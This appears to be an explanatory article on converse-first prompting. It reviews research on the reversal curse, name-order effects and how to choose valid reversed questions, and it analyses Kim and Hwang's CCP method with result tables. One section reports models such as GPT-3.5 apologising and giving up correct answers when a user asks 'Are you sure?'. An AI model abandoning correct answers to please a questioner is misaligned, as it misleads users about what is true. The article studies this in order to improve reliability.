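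Both models are now very old, and current models that reason before they reply don't have to commit to an answer in the first word. The problem can return if a user switches off the reasoning and asks for a one-word answer. In converse-first prompting, a one-word answer to the reversed question is this kind of early commitment, and it is still in the conversation when the user asks the direct question.

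### Why one direction may be better known

If a model's first answer can influence its second, it matters whether the model is more likely to answer the reversed question or the direct one correctly. The two questions may logically depend on the same fact, but a model can be more accurate when asked about it in one direction.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then could not answer the reversed question, "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?", and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Using larger models or training on several paraphrases of each fact did not help.

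Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on questions about real celebrities and their parents. It answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence because they could not see GPT-4's training data. They guess that the training text mentions the parent before the celebrity less often than the reverse.

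The reversal curse applies to facts that a model learned in training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A". This might help converse-first prompting, because the model's first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second. A fact that the model could recall in only one direction would then be available in both, provided the first question asked for it in the direction the model knows.

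One cause of the curse is that most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM models, which learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, are more robust to it. Another cause is that most facts are rare. A few names appear in text very often and most appear hardly at all, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that this is why the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens. When they trained models on text in both forward and reversed word order, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, the models did far better at reversal tasks.

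#### Recalling a name and judging a pair

In most of these tests, the model has to produce a name. A question like "Is A older than B?" supplies both names, so the model only has to answer yes or no, which may be easier.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses invented biographies to compare producing a name with choosing one from a list. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, Llama 3 8B scored only 2.7 out of 100 when it had to produce the name from the description. But when it could choose from four names, it picked the right one 78.3% of the time. The model had learned a connection between name and description that it could use when it was given the name.

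The results were almost the opposite when the training sentences put the description first. The model scored 86.1 at producing the name. But when the question gave both the description and the right name, it picked that name from four options only 31.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the facts nearly always began with a name, and these models had not learned to get from the name to the description.

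More recent models show a similar difference between recall and recognition. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name or date. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33% of them reliably across different wordings and directions. The models did worse on reverse questions, which ask for whichever thing the passage mentions first, than on direct ones, but this gap disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Thinking let models recall 40–65% of the stored facts they otherwise could not, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

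These results suggest that the reversal curse is a smaller problem for many comparisons than its name implies. To decide whether A is older than B, a model can use each person's name to recall their date of birth, and it needs the same two dates for the reversed question. The curse is more relevant to a relation that a model may have learned as a single fact, such as who is whose mother, but even then a yes-or-no question gives the model both names.

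#### Famous and little-known names

Even when both names are in the question, their order can change the answer. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo2-13B, an open model, which accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

The researchers suspected that the difference came from how often each name appears in the training text. They used the OLMo models because the developers publish that text, which companies rarely do. They built a searchable index of 11 terabytes of it and counted mentions of the people and places in a large database of facts. They then chose true facts that linked a name with at least 100,000 mentions to a rarer one. Each fact used one of four symmetric relations, such as "married to", so both versions of the question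 should get the same answer.

For each fact, the researchers tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names and counted it as recognised if the model said yes to any of them. The following results are for OLMo2-32B on pairs whose rarer name had no more than 1,000 mentions:

| Relation | Pairs | Recognised with the common name first | Recognised with the rare name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 1,005 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
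| Sibling of | 1,707 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 894 | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Borders | 12,718 | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for three of the relations, but not for borders. The gap narrowed as the rarer name became more common. For siblings, it fell from 11.1 percentage points to 4.8 when the rarer name had 1,000 to 10,000 mentions, and to 0.7 when it had 10,000 to 100,000. When both names had at least 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference for any relation. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, although their training text may be different.

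He et al. conjecture that well-known people and places are more often the subject of a sentence, and so come first. Training text would then contain "Diego Maradona has a brother, Raul" more often than the reverse. They did not test this by changing the training text. Every fact they asked about was true, so yes was always the right answer. The results would look the same if putting a famous name first simply made a model more likely to say yes. A test with false pairs would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

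The test did not include comparisons such as "older than", so its percentages are little help in estimating how often order would matter for them. But its results weaken the assumption that a model will judge a pair equally well in both directions as long as it can see both names.

### A check after the answer can act as a challenge

A user could also ask the direct question first and then the reversed question as a check. But the model may treat any further question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

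In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) replied "Are you sure?" whenever GPT-3.5 answered a question correctly. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several pieces of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 22.0%, which means the model abandoned two thirds of its correct answers. On puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points.

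The researchers read the responses from GPT-3.5 and two other models and found that the changed answers typically began with an apology. Sometimes a model then worked through the problem correctly but still gave a wrong answer, apparently because it had already admitted a mistake. This resembles snowballing, because the rest of the reply had to fit the apology.

A challenge can also lead a model to correct a real mistake. When challenged, GPT-3.5 corrected about 27% of its wrong answers on StrategyQA, but it gave up a much larger share of its correct ones. Among other models, Google's PaLM 2 Bison lost only 3% of its correct answers to commonsense questions after being asked "Are you sure?", while the open model Vicuna-13B lost 40%.

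Reasoning helped here as well. With three wordings of the challenge, GPT-3.5 lost an average of 55.7% of its correct StrategyQA answers. When Xie and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to both the original question and the challenge, it lost 24.1%, and it more often reconsidered the problem instead of apologising straight away.

The researchers did not test reversed questions, which are milder than "Are you sure?" because they do not suggest that anything is wrong. Current models may also be less likely to change their answers when questioned. Still, asking the reversed question first reduces the risk that the model will abandon a correct answer to the direct question, because it has not yet given one. But if the two questions mean the same thing, the model may treat the second as a request to reconsider and change an answer that was right.

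### Which effects researchers have tested together

Most of this evidence comes from tasks without a reversed question. Kim and Hwang provide the closest test of converse-first prompting, but it covers only some of the possible effects.

The most direct test of an earlier statement's effect compared two versions of the method. One version flipped the model's answer to the opposite question and used the result as the final answer. In the full version, the model saw its first answer but judged the direct question again. The full version was more accurate with Llama 3 8B on both sets of questions tested. If the model had always stayed consistent with its first answer, the two versions would have been equally accurate. It must sometimes have departed from a wrong first answer, so a mistake does not always carry forward.

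The evidence on whether extra computation explains the gain is indirect. CCP beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which also has the model write text before its verdict, so writing text first probably does not explain the gain by itself. But the researchers did not keep the length of the text equal between the two methods. They also found that one opposite question worked better than three, five or seven, which would be surprising if only the amount of text mattered.

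Their test provides little evidence about recalled facts, because the model answered from short passages already in the prompt. It also does not isolate the effect of attention to the relation word, although this was part of the reason for the method. Someone could separate these effects by replacing the reversed question with an unrelated comparison of the same length, or with a plain statement of the two relevant facts. If either replacement worked equally well, the improvement would not depend on the reversal.

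## Choosing the reversed question

A user can reverse "Is A older than B?" in three ways, and the best one depends on the relation and on the mistake the user wants to catch. A badly chosen reversal can be worse than none, because two correct answers may look like a contradiction and the model may then change one of them to a wrong answer. Choosing a good reversal for a new relation takes a few minutes, and the user can reuse it for every later question about that relation.

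### A procedure

1. Write the question as a relation between two named things, and settle what the words mean. "Does France border Brazil?" has a different answer depending on whether French Guiana counts as France.
2. Imagine a case where the answer is yes, then swap the names. If the answer must still be yes, the relation is symmetric. If it must now be no, the relation is asymmetric. If it could be either, the relation is neither.
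3. Look for a pair where the answer is no in both directions, either because of a tie or because the relation doesn't rank the two things at all.
4. Choose the type of reversal. An equivalent reversal works for any relation that has a clear converse. An opposite question works only if the relation is asymmetric.
5. Write down the four possible pairs of answers. For each, find a real case in which both answers would be correct, or explain why there can't be one.

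The answers to "Is A a parent of B?" and "Is B a parent of A?" contradict each other only if both are yes, because nobody is a parent of their own parent. The other three pairs of answers are all possible. If A is Elizabeth II and B is Charles III, the answers are yes and then no. Swapping the names gives no and then yes. For two unrelated people, both answers are no.

The last step is easy to skip, and published tests contain mistakes that it would have caught. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from others or contradicts them. One of their templates says that A is next to B and B is next to C, and treats "A is next to C" as a contradiction. But three people at a small round table are all next to each other. "Next to" is not transitive, which means only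 that the conclusion doesn't always follow. It would be the same mistake to conclude that two people can't love each other because "loves" is not symmetric. A program checked the labels against logical rules, but this check can't catch an error in the rules themselves.

### Six relations

| Direct question | Equivalent reversal | Opposite question | Can the direct and opposite questions both get no? | Tempting wrong reversal |
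|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A older than B? | Is B younger than A? | Is B older than A? | only if they are the same age | Is B not older than A? |
| Is A a parent of B? | Is B a child of A? | Is B a parent of A? | yes | Is B the son of A? |
| Is A part of B? | Does B have A as a part? | Is B part of A? | yes | Does B contain A? |
| Does A border B? | Does B border A? | none | – | "Does B border A?", used as an opposite question |
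| Is A south of B? | Is B north of A? | Is B south of A? | only at the same latitude | Is B in the north of A? |
| Did A cause B? | Did B result from A? | Did B cause A? | yes | Did A happen before B? |

When a tie is possible, "Is B at least as old as A?" is a better reversal of "Is A older than B?" than "Is B not older than A?" Exactly one of the first two questions has the answer yes, whatever the ages, so two yeses or two noes are a contradiction. "Is B not older than A?" should get the same answer as the direct question, except when A and B are the same age. Then the right answer to it is yes and the right answer to the direct question is no. Using "at least as" works for anything measured on a single scale, such as height or latitude, but not for "parent of", which has no scale.

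If the original question asks whether A is the parent of B, "son" is too narrow for the reversed question, because B may be a daughter. A converse has to cover exactly the same pairs as the original relation.

**Part of.** Qi and colleagues paraphrase "has a part called" as "contains". This works for a sword and its hilt but would fail for a museum and its visitors, because the museum contains them but they aren't part of it. The opposite question, "Is B part of A?", is safer because it keeps the same words. Yuan and Vlachos (2025) use an example of this kind in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*: if Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore, then LRT Singapore is not part of Nibong LRT Station. They call such relations antisymmetric, but they give the word the earlier definition of asymmetric. In mathematics, an antisymmetric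 relation may also hold between a thing and itself, but this makes no difference when A and B are different things.

**Borders.** Swapping the names gives an equivalent reversal, so a correct model should answer yes both times about France and Spain. No reversal of "borders" gives an opposite question, because the relation is symmetric. A user who suspects a yes-bias has to ask a negated question instead, such as "Do A and B have no border in common?"

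The reverse of "south of" is "north of", not "in the north of", which usually means inside the northern part. Algeria is south of France, but France is not in the north of Algeria. One of the solved examples that Qi and colleagues gave their models treats "in the south of China" and "in the north of China" as converses. Large regions can also cover many of the same latitudes, as Chile and Argentina do, so it is better to ask about two cities.

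**Caused.** If an earthquake caused a tsunami, the earthquake came first, but many things happen before a tsunami without causing it. "Did A happen before B?" is therefore not equivalent to "Did A cause B?", but it can still expose a mistake. A model contradicts itself if it says that A caused B but did not happen before B. Software testers also use one-way implications like this. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of tests that compare a program's answers to related inputs, describes a tool for database queries that checks whether one result is the same as another, a subset of it or a superset. The opposite question, "Did B cause A?", is a reliable check only when A and B are two particular events. Insomnia can cause anxiety and anxiety can cause insomnia, so for conditions like these, yes may be the right answer to both questions.

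### What each reversal can detect

A model that answers yes to everything will appear consistent if the reversed question is equivalent to the direct one. Asking the opposite question reveals the problem, because the model contradicts itself by answering yes to both.

A tester who swaps the names only in symmetric relations can mistake an unreliable model for a nearly perfect one, as a 2026 test by Yuan and Vlachos shows. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, almost always answered that the second statement followed from the first. It therefore scored 99.7% on 9,374 questions such as whether "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob". It got none of 2,869 questions right when the second statement was impossible, for example that Alice is married to Alice.

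Of the 18 models tested, all with 9 billion parameters or fewer, seven accepted more than 80% of the valid conclusions but recognised less than 1% of the contradictions. Another five also recognised less than 1% of the contradictions, but they accepted almost none of the valid conclusions either, so their failure is little evidence of bias. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, recognising 89% of contradictions and only 5% of valid conclusions.

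A model may have faults other than a general preference for yes. The next table shows which reversals of "Is A older than B?" would expose each of four simple faults, assuming A and B cannot be the same age.

| Fault | Equivalent reversal: "Is B younger than A?" | Names swapped: "Is B older than A?" | Relation replaced: "Is A younger than B?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes, or always says no | misses it | exposes it | exposes it |
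| Reads "younger" as "older" | exposes it | misses it | exposes it |
| Takes the first person named to be the older | exposes it | exposes it | misses it |
| Recalls the same wrong ages every time | misses it | misses it | misses it |

Suppose A is older than B, and the model treats whichever is named first as the older. It correctly answers yes to "Is A older than B?" and no to "Is A younger than B?". But it also answers no to "Is B younger than A?", because B is now named first, and this contradicts its other two answers.

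Each reversal misses a different one of the first three faults, so any two reversals together expose all three. No reversal exposes the last fault.

An equivalent reversal also misses a fault that Arcuschin and colleagues call answer flipping. In some of their pairs, a model reasoned identically about both questions but failed to switch its verdict between yes and no. An equivalent reversal should get the same verdict as the original question, so it can't reveal this failure.

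#### When a model leans towards no

A check that looks only for two yeses would miss many mistakes by a model that tends to answer "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports this tendency in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When the researcher replaced a choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question in English, where "no" stood for the second label, answers equivalent to that label rose by 31% to 203%. But when the question asked whether the model *disagreed*, "no" stood for the first label, and all five models answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied, so they may have been biased towards the second label rather than the word "no". There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The study used only legal texts and its models are now old, so a current model may lean either way on other subjects.

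The choice of reversed question matters most for relations like "parent of". If A and B are strangers, the correct answer is no to "Is A a parent of B?", to the equivalent question "Is B a child of A?", and to the opposite question "Is B a parent of A?" A model that always says no would get all three right, so only a negated question, such as "Is it false that A is a parent of B?", can expose it. For "older than", the opposite question also exposes such a model, unless the two people are the same age.

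#### Keeping the relation word the same

Replacing the relation brings in a new word, which may affect the answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested six models on comparisons where the answer was "more", "less" or "equal". When one of these words appeared in the question, the models chose it more often, even when it was wrong. With "equal" in the question, models answered "equal" in up to 94% of the cases where that was wrong, but they almost never made this mistake with neutral wording. The wording generally affected GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than the smaller models. This is also a reason not to check for ties by asking the model "Are they equal?" just before the direct question.

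Swapping only the names avoids this problem, because both questions contain "older". It also exposes a yes-bias and a preference for the first name. Judging by what each reversal can detect, it is probably the best single choice for most comparisons. Kim and Hwang tested opposite questions as a first step but did not compare them with equivalent reversals.

Equivalent reversals are still useful, and for a symmetric relation they are the only option. "Contradicts" is symmetric because if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. In a small experiment on mathematical sentences, *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that 49 of 495 contradiction verdicts were not the same in both directions. Swapping the sentences therefore showed that about one in ten verdicts was unreliable.

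### ConvRe and unfamiliar definitions

An equivalent reversal works only if the model understands the converse relation, such as knowing that "child of" is the converse of "parent of". ConvRe, by Qi and colleagues, is the best-known test with "converse relations" in its title, but it doesn't test that knowledge. GPT-4's score on ConvRe, which was far below chance, therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

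ConvRe contains 17 relations and 1,240 triples from public databases of facts. Each triple is made up of two names and a relation between them. For example, (sword, has part, hilt) normally means that a sword has a part called a hilt. In the difficult half of the test, the prompt keeps the relation's name but reverses its meaning: "(x, has part, y) indicates that y has a part called x."

The model does two tasks, each with two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the first, Re2Text, the model sees an incomplete triple such as (?, has part, hilt) and chooses the sentence that expresses it. Under the reversed definition, the right choice is "Find an entity that is a part of hilt", though a reader would probably think first of things that have a hilt. In the second, Text2Re, the model sees a sentence and chooses the triple that matches it.

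The researchers tested GPT, Claude and Flan-T5 models from 2023 or earlier. Larger models usually did better with ordinary definitions and worse with reversed ones, although there were exceptions. The pattern was very clear for Google's Flan-T5 models on Text2Re:

| Model | Ordinary definition | Reversed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Flan-T5 Base | 51.2% | 50.2% |
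| Flan-T5 Large | 77.3% | 21.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 90.6% | 17.8% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 97.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 93.6% | 17.1% |

The largest Flan-T5 model scored 4.8%, where guessing would give about 50%, so it was applying the ordinary meaning almost every time. The better a model knew that meaning, the more often it got the reversed questions wrong. On Re2Text, GPT-4's score fell from 98.7% to 22.7%, and then to 16.4% when the researchers reworded the correct option to look less like the triple.

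When the researchers replaced the familiar names with "relation R", GPT-4's scores with reversed definitions rose to 56% on Re2Text and 51% on Text2Re. This supports the idea that the familiar names had led it towards the wrong answer. But both scores are close to chance, which suggests that GPT-4 had trouble following the definitions even without those names.

#### Hints and solved examples

Adding a warning that the definition was unconventional and a reminder to watch the order of the names raised GPT-4's score on Re2Text from 22.7% to 37.7% but barely changed its score on Text2Re. The same additions lowered both scores for Claude 1.

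Solved examples helped GPT-4 much more when they included reasoning. On the harder wording of Re2Text, three examples with answers alone raised its score from about 16% to 23%. Adding the warning and written-out reasoning raised it to 93.0%. When the examples used different wording from the test, the same method reached only 70.4%. On Text2Re, GPT-4 scored only 52.7% even with the best version, and Claude 1 did worse with the examples, the warning and the reasoning than with none of them.

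#### What this means for reversed questions

In converse-first prompting, "younger than" keeps its ordinary meaning, so a model that ignores strange definitions and relies on ordinary usage could answer "Is B younger than A?" correctly even though it would fail ConvRe. GPT-4's high scores with ordinary definitions are closer to what a user needs, but those questions test matching phrases to triples rather than comparing facts about the world. Weaker models got some of them right by matching words. When the researchers reworded an option in Re2Text, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with ordinary definitions fell from 83.5% to 49.0%, while GPT-4's fell only to 93.5%.

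The closest evidence for current models comes from a different set of redefined words. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions whose prompts gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. GPT-4's failure in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the best current models, but at least one recent model still often uses the word's usual meaning.

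A missing definition is a more likely problem in practice. A contract may define "subsidiary" narrowly on another page. Without the local definition, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. Reversing such a question may not help, because a model can misunderstand the word in the same way both times. In one test, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, while a definition it wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. If a relation has a special meaning, the user should copy the document's definition and put it before the reversed question.

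### Templates and questions written by a model

Someone who often asks the same kind of question can use a fixed template for the direct question and its reversal, with software filling in the names. The user then has to check the wording only once. Drowzee, a testing tool described in the same survey of metamorphic testing, uses fixed rules of this kind. It takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and derives new ones by negating them, swapping the names in symmetric relations, inverting relations or chaining them together.

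Templates also make it easy to build large tests. Yuan and Vlachos used them in their 2025 dataset to produce 400,000 examples from 14 relations, though they acknowledge that the sentences lack variety. A mistake in a template affects every question built from it, and the "next to" template produced 2,088 questions in one version of their later test.

A model can also write the reversed question itself, as in the method of Kim and Hwang. This is the practical option when users can ask about anything, since no list of templates covers every relation. But the model may make a mistake in any question it writes, and if it misunderstands the relation when writing the question, it may misunderstand it the same way when answering.

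Wu and Xiao provide some evidence on how reliable model-written questions are. They had a model write multiple-choice questions and proposed answers, then had two other models check 20 questions from each of four sets. Both checkers supported the proposed answer to 18 of the 20 questions about an invented vocabulary whose definitions the researchers had fixed in advance, compared with 13 for contracts, 5 for the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange and 3 for slang from Reddit. The checkers often found that the available text wasn't enough to determine the answer. These were not reversed questions, but the results suggest that a model will reverse "older than" more reliably than a vague relation such as "influenced".

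A sensible compromise is to use templates for common relations and let a model write the rest, with checks on each new question.

#### Catching a bad reversal

Swapping A and B in "Is A older than B?" gives an opposite question, and so does replacing "older" with "younger". Making both changes gives an equivalent question, "Is B younger than A?" A model asked for the opposite might make both changes by mistake, and software that treats the question as an opposite would then report two correct yeses as a contradiction. A program can catch this mistake if it has a list of converse pairs such as "older" and "younger".

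If a reversed question is equivalent to the direct one, someone who hasn't seen the direct question should be able to recover its meaning by reversing the question again. For example, "Does B contain A?" turns back into "Is A inside B?", so it is not an equivalent reversal of "Is A part of B?"

The user should test the reversed question on several awkward cases, because one ordinary example is not enough. "Is B the son of A?" works for Elizabeth II and Charles III but fails for Elizabeth II and Princess Anne. The cases should include a tie, two unrelated things and a pair for which the relation holds in the other direction. The user should work out the right answers before showing the questions to the model. If those answers don't fit together as expected, the reversal is wrong. If they do fit but the model gets them wrong, the reversal is valid but the model may need simpler wording.

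When a model writes the questions, a second model can judge whether the direct and reversed questions should get the same answer or cannot both be answered yes. The software can discard the reversed question if this judgement differs from what the first model intended. Arcuschin and colleagues' filter rejected many good questions, but here a false alarm removes only one reversed question. If nobody can repair a doubtful reversal, it is safer to ask only the direct question.

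## Running the check: the reversed question first, then the direct one

CCP, Kim and Hwang's method, calls a model three times per question. The model writes an opposite question, answers it, and then answers the direct question in the same conversation. No step requires knowing the right answer, so the method works on new questions as well as on test sets.

### The three steps

One example in the prompts is about two astronauts. Farkas, an air force captain, went into space on Soyuz 36 on 26 May 1980, and McBride flew on the space shuttle Challenger in October 1984. The direct question is whether Farkas went into space before McBride.

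1. The model writes the opposite question. The prompt asks for one related question that would help to decide whether the original is correct. It never mentions opposites, but three examples show "before" changing to "after" or the reverse. Here the result is whether Farkas went into space after McBride.
2. The model answers the opposite question. A new prompt contains the article, the direct question and the opposite question, and asks for an answer to the opposite question only. The example answer gives both dates, observes that 1980 is before 1984, and concludes "no".
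3. The model answers the direct question, which the next message repeats. The example answer compares the two dates again and concludes "yes".

CCP changes "before" to "after" but keeps Farkas and McBride in the same order. The reversed question is therefore the opposite of the direct one, not an equivalent such as whether McBride went into space after Farkas. So CCP misses a model that treats the first event mentioned as the earlier one. Swapping the events would expose that fault, but Kim and Hwang did not try it.

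The model has already read the direct question when it answers the opposite one, so only the order of the answers is reversed. Hiding the direct question until the third step would be a slightly different check, which Kim and Hwang's results do not cover.

In the third step, Kim and Hwang instruct the model to treat its first answer as additional information. The example answer therefore goes back to the dates instead of just turning "no" into "yes". They wanted this because the first answer may be wrong, and a model that only reversed it would carry the mistake over.

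The same steps could work for "Is A older than B?" when the user has no article to supply. The user would first ask whether A is younger than B, or whether B is older than A, and tell the model to give both dates of birth before its verdict. The next message would ask the direct question and tell the model to look at the dates again. Asking for the dates matters because a bare yes or no commits the model to an answer early, which can lead to snowballing. But Kim and Hwang supplied a text in all their main tests, so using the method on facts that a model has to remember is an extrapolation.

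### Tests on three sets of questions

Kim and Hwang used three existing datasets:

- TempEvalQA-Bi has 448 yes-or-no questions about the order of two events in a text. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, built it by taking questions with "before" or "after" and adding a second version of each with the other word. This gives 224 pairs.
- TRACIE has 4,248 combinations of a story and a hypothesis, and the hypothesis can involve an event that the story only implies. In one story, Chad's baseball cap falls off on a roller coaster and he finds it after the ride. The model has to judge whether he started looking for it after he got off.
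- MCTACO has 9,442 combinations of a question and a possible answer. They test common sense about how long things last, how often they happen, when they typically happen, in what order, and whether they are still the case.

The first two sets are more relevant to reversed questions. For MCTACO, the model's "opposite" question might replace "1 year" with "centuries", or one event with another, and the answer to the new question often doesn't determine the answer to the original.

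The four models were Llama 3 in its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4o on at most 1,000 items from each set, and GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama on at most 2,000. All four models answered every item in TempEvalQA-Bi.

The experiments compared CCP with five other methods. In one, the model answered directly, and in another, it wrote a chain of thought first. In voting, it answered 40 times and the most common answer won. In reflection, it revised its own first answer. In debate, three copies of the model discussed the question over two rounds. Every method had three worked examples in its prompt.

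Each cell below gives accuracy on TempEvalQA-Bi and then the inconsistency metric, both in per cent. A lower inconsistency figure is better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.4 / 57.6 | 76.6 / 39.7 | 78.8 / 36.6 | 86.4 / 20.1 |
| Chain of thought | 69.6 / 50.0 | 80.4 / 31.3 | 81.3 / 29.0 | 90.4 / 17.4 |
| Voting | 70.8 / 49.6 | – | 85.5 / 21.9 | 91.7 / 14.7 |
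| Reflection | 63.6 / 44.6 | 77.0 / 35.3 | 86.8 / 22.8 | 93.1 / 11.2 |
| Debate | 67.6 / 52.2 | 81.0 / 32.6 | 86.4 / 24.6 | 90.8 / 11.2 |
| CCP | 75.9 / 32.7 | 87.3 / 19.2 | 88.8 / 19.6 | 93.8 / 8.0 |

CCP came first with every model on both measures. Its lead over direct answers is large, and the other methods are a fairer comparison because a user who cares about accuracy would probably use some kind of reasoning anyway. For GPT-4o, CCP beat reflection by 0.7 points, or three questions out of 448. The researchers ran each method once, and a second run could easily reverse a gap of that size. CCP's lead was larger with the Llama models. The 8B version answered 23 more questions correctly with CCP than with voting, its next best method, and the 70B version answered 28 more than with debate.

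The larger sets give firmer evidence:

| Model | TRACIE, chain of thought | TRACIE, CCP | MCTACO, chain of thought | MCTACO, CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.0 / 56.0 | 68.8 / 39.8 | 77.6 / 63.4 | 78.7 / 57.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.1 / 31.8 | 86.5 / 12.0 | 85.9 / 46.9 | 89.4 / 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.2 / 42.7 | 82.5 / 20.2 | 80.9 / 58.9 | 87.8 / 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.2 / 32.4 | 85.8 / 17.6 | 84.4 / 49.7 | 90.4 / 35.0 |

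The strongest evidence for the method comes from TRACIE. Chain of thought barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy there (80.1% without it, 80.2% with it) and made the model's answers less consistent, while CCP raised accuracy by more than five points. CCP also beat the best of the five other methods on TRACIE by 3.1 to 7.9 points, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested MCTACO in its original multiple-choice form. GPT-4o-mini chose exactly the right set of answers for 58.9% of questions with CCP and 51.7% with chain of thought. GPT-4o scored nearly the same with both methods, at 66.2% with CCP and 65.6% with chain of thought.

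### Taking the method apart

#### Flipping the first answer

Kim and Hwang reported only the inconsistency metric for the version that skips the third step and instead flips the answer to the opposite question. With Llama 3 8B, this version's inconsistency was 60.3% on TempEvalQA-Bi, compared with 32.7% for full CCP, and 61.6% on TRACIE, compared with 39.8% for full CCP.

Flipping every answer can't make the two conversations agree with each other, which helps explain its poor result. Suppose a model says yes to everything. To answer "Was A before B?", the program asks whether A was after B, gets a yes and flips it to no. To answer "Was A after B?", it asks whether A was before B, gets another yes and flips that to no as well. The model's two contradictory yeses become two noes, which also contradict each other.

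A model that went through all three steps but always made its final answer fit its first would do no better. If the first answers were the same in both versions and the generated questions were true opposites, the drop from 60.3% to 32.7% means that the model's final answer did not fit its first in more than a quarter of the pairs.

The wording of the user's last message therefore probably matters. Asking "So is A before B?" may lead the model to take its answer from what it has just written, while asking it to look at the evidence again is closer to what Kim and Hwang tested.

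#### One combined prompt

CCP normally uses a separate prompt to write the opposite question. The researchers also tested a shorter version in which the model writes the opposite question and answers both questions in response to a single prompt.

| Model and set | Chain of thought | Combined prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TempEvalQA-Bi | 69.6 / 50.0 | 75.4 / 33.9 | 75.9 / 32.7 |
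| Llama 3 8B, TRACIE | 63.0 / 56.0 | 66.8 / 46.7 | 68.8 / 39.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MCTACO | 77.6 / 63.4 | 83.1 / 53.7 | 78.7 / 57.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TempEvalQA-Bi | 81.3 / 29.0 | 80.8 / 27.7 | 88.8 / 19.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TRACIE | 73.2 / 42.7 | 79.0 / 28.0 | 82.5 / 20.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MCTACO | 80.9 / 58.9 | 87.1 / 52.1 | 87.8 / 42.1 |

Kim and Hwang describe the loss from combining the prompts as slight. That is fair for most results, but GPT-4o-mini lost eight points of accuracy on TempEvalQA-Bi and scored just below chain of thought. Llama 3 8B, however, did better with the combined prompt on MCTACO. The effect is fairly delicate if merging two prompts can remove it, so anyone who adapts the method should test the adapted version.

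#### Generated and retrieved questions

Because MCTACO already groups similar questions, the researchers also tried taking a related question from the same group instead of having the model write the opposite one. All four models were less inconsistent with questions they wrote themselves, and Llama 3 8B was less inconsistent on every question type in the set. This was true even though some of the generated questions may have been wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to the dataset, which often has no good related question.

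This is not evidence against templates. Retrieving a loosely related question is very different from filling in a template that always turns "before" into "after", and the comparison left out the two sets where such a template would work.

#### More worked examples

CCP's prompts show the model more solved questions than an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, because every example comes with its related questions. On MCTACO, CCP's prompt had 11 example answers from three passages, while the chain-of-thought prompt had only 3. The extra examples alone might have helped, so Kim and Hwang also gave Llama 3 8B a chain-of-thought prompt with 12 examples.

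| Method | Example answers in the prompt | Accuracy | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 3 | 77.6 | 63.4 |
| Chain of thought | 12 | 78.9 | 60.0 |
| CCP | 11 | 78.7 | 57.7 |
| CCP | 26 | 85.0 | 49.8 |

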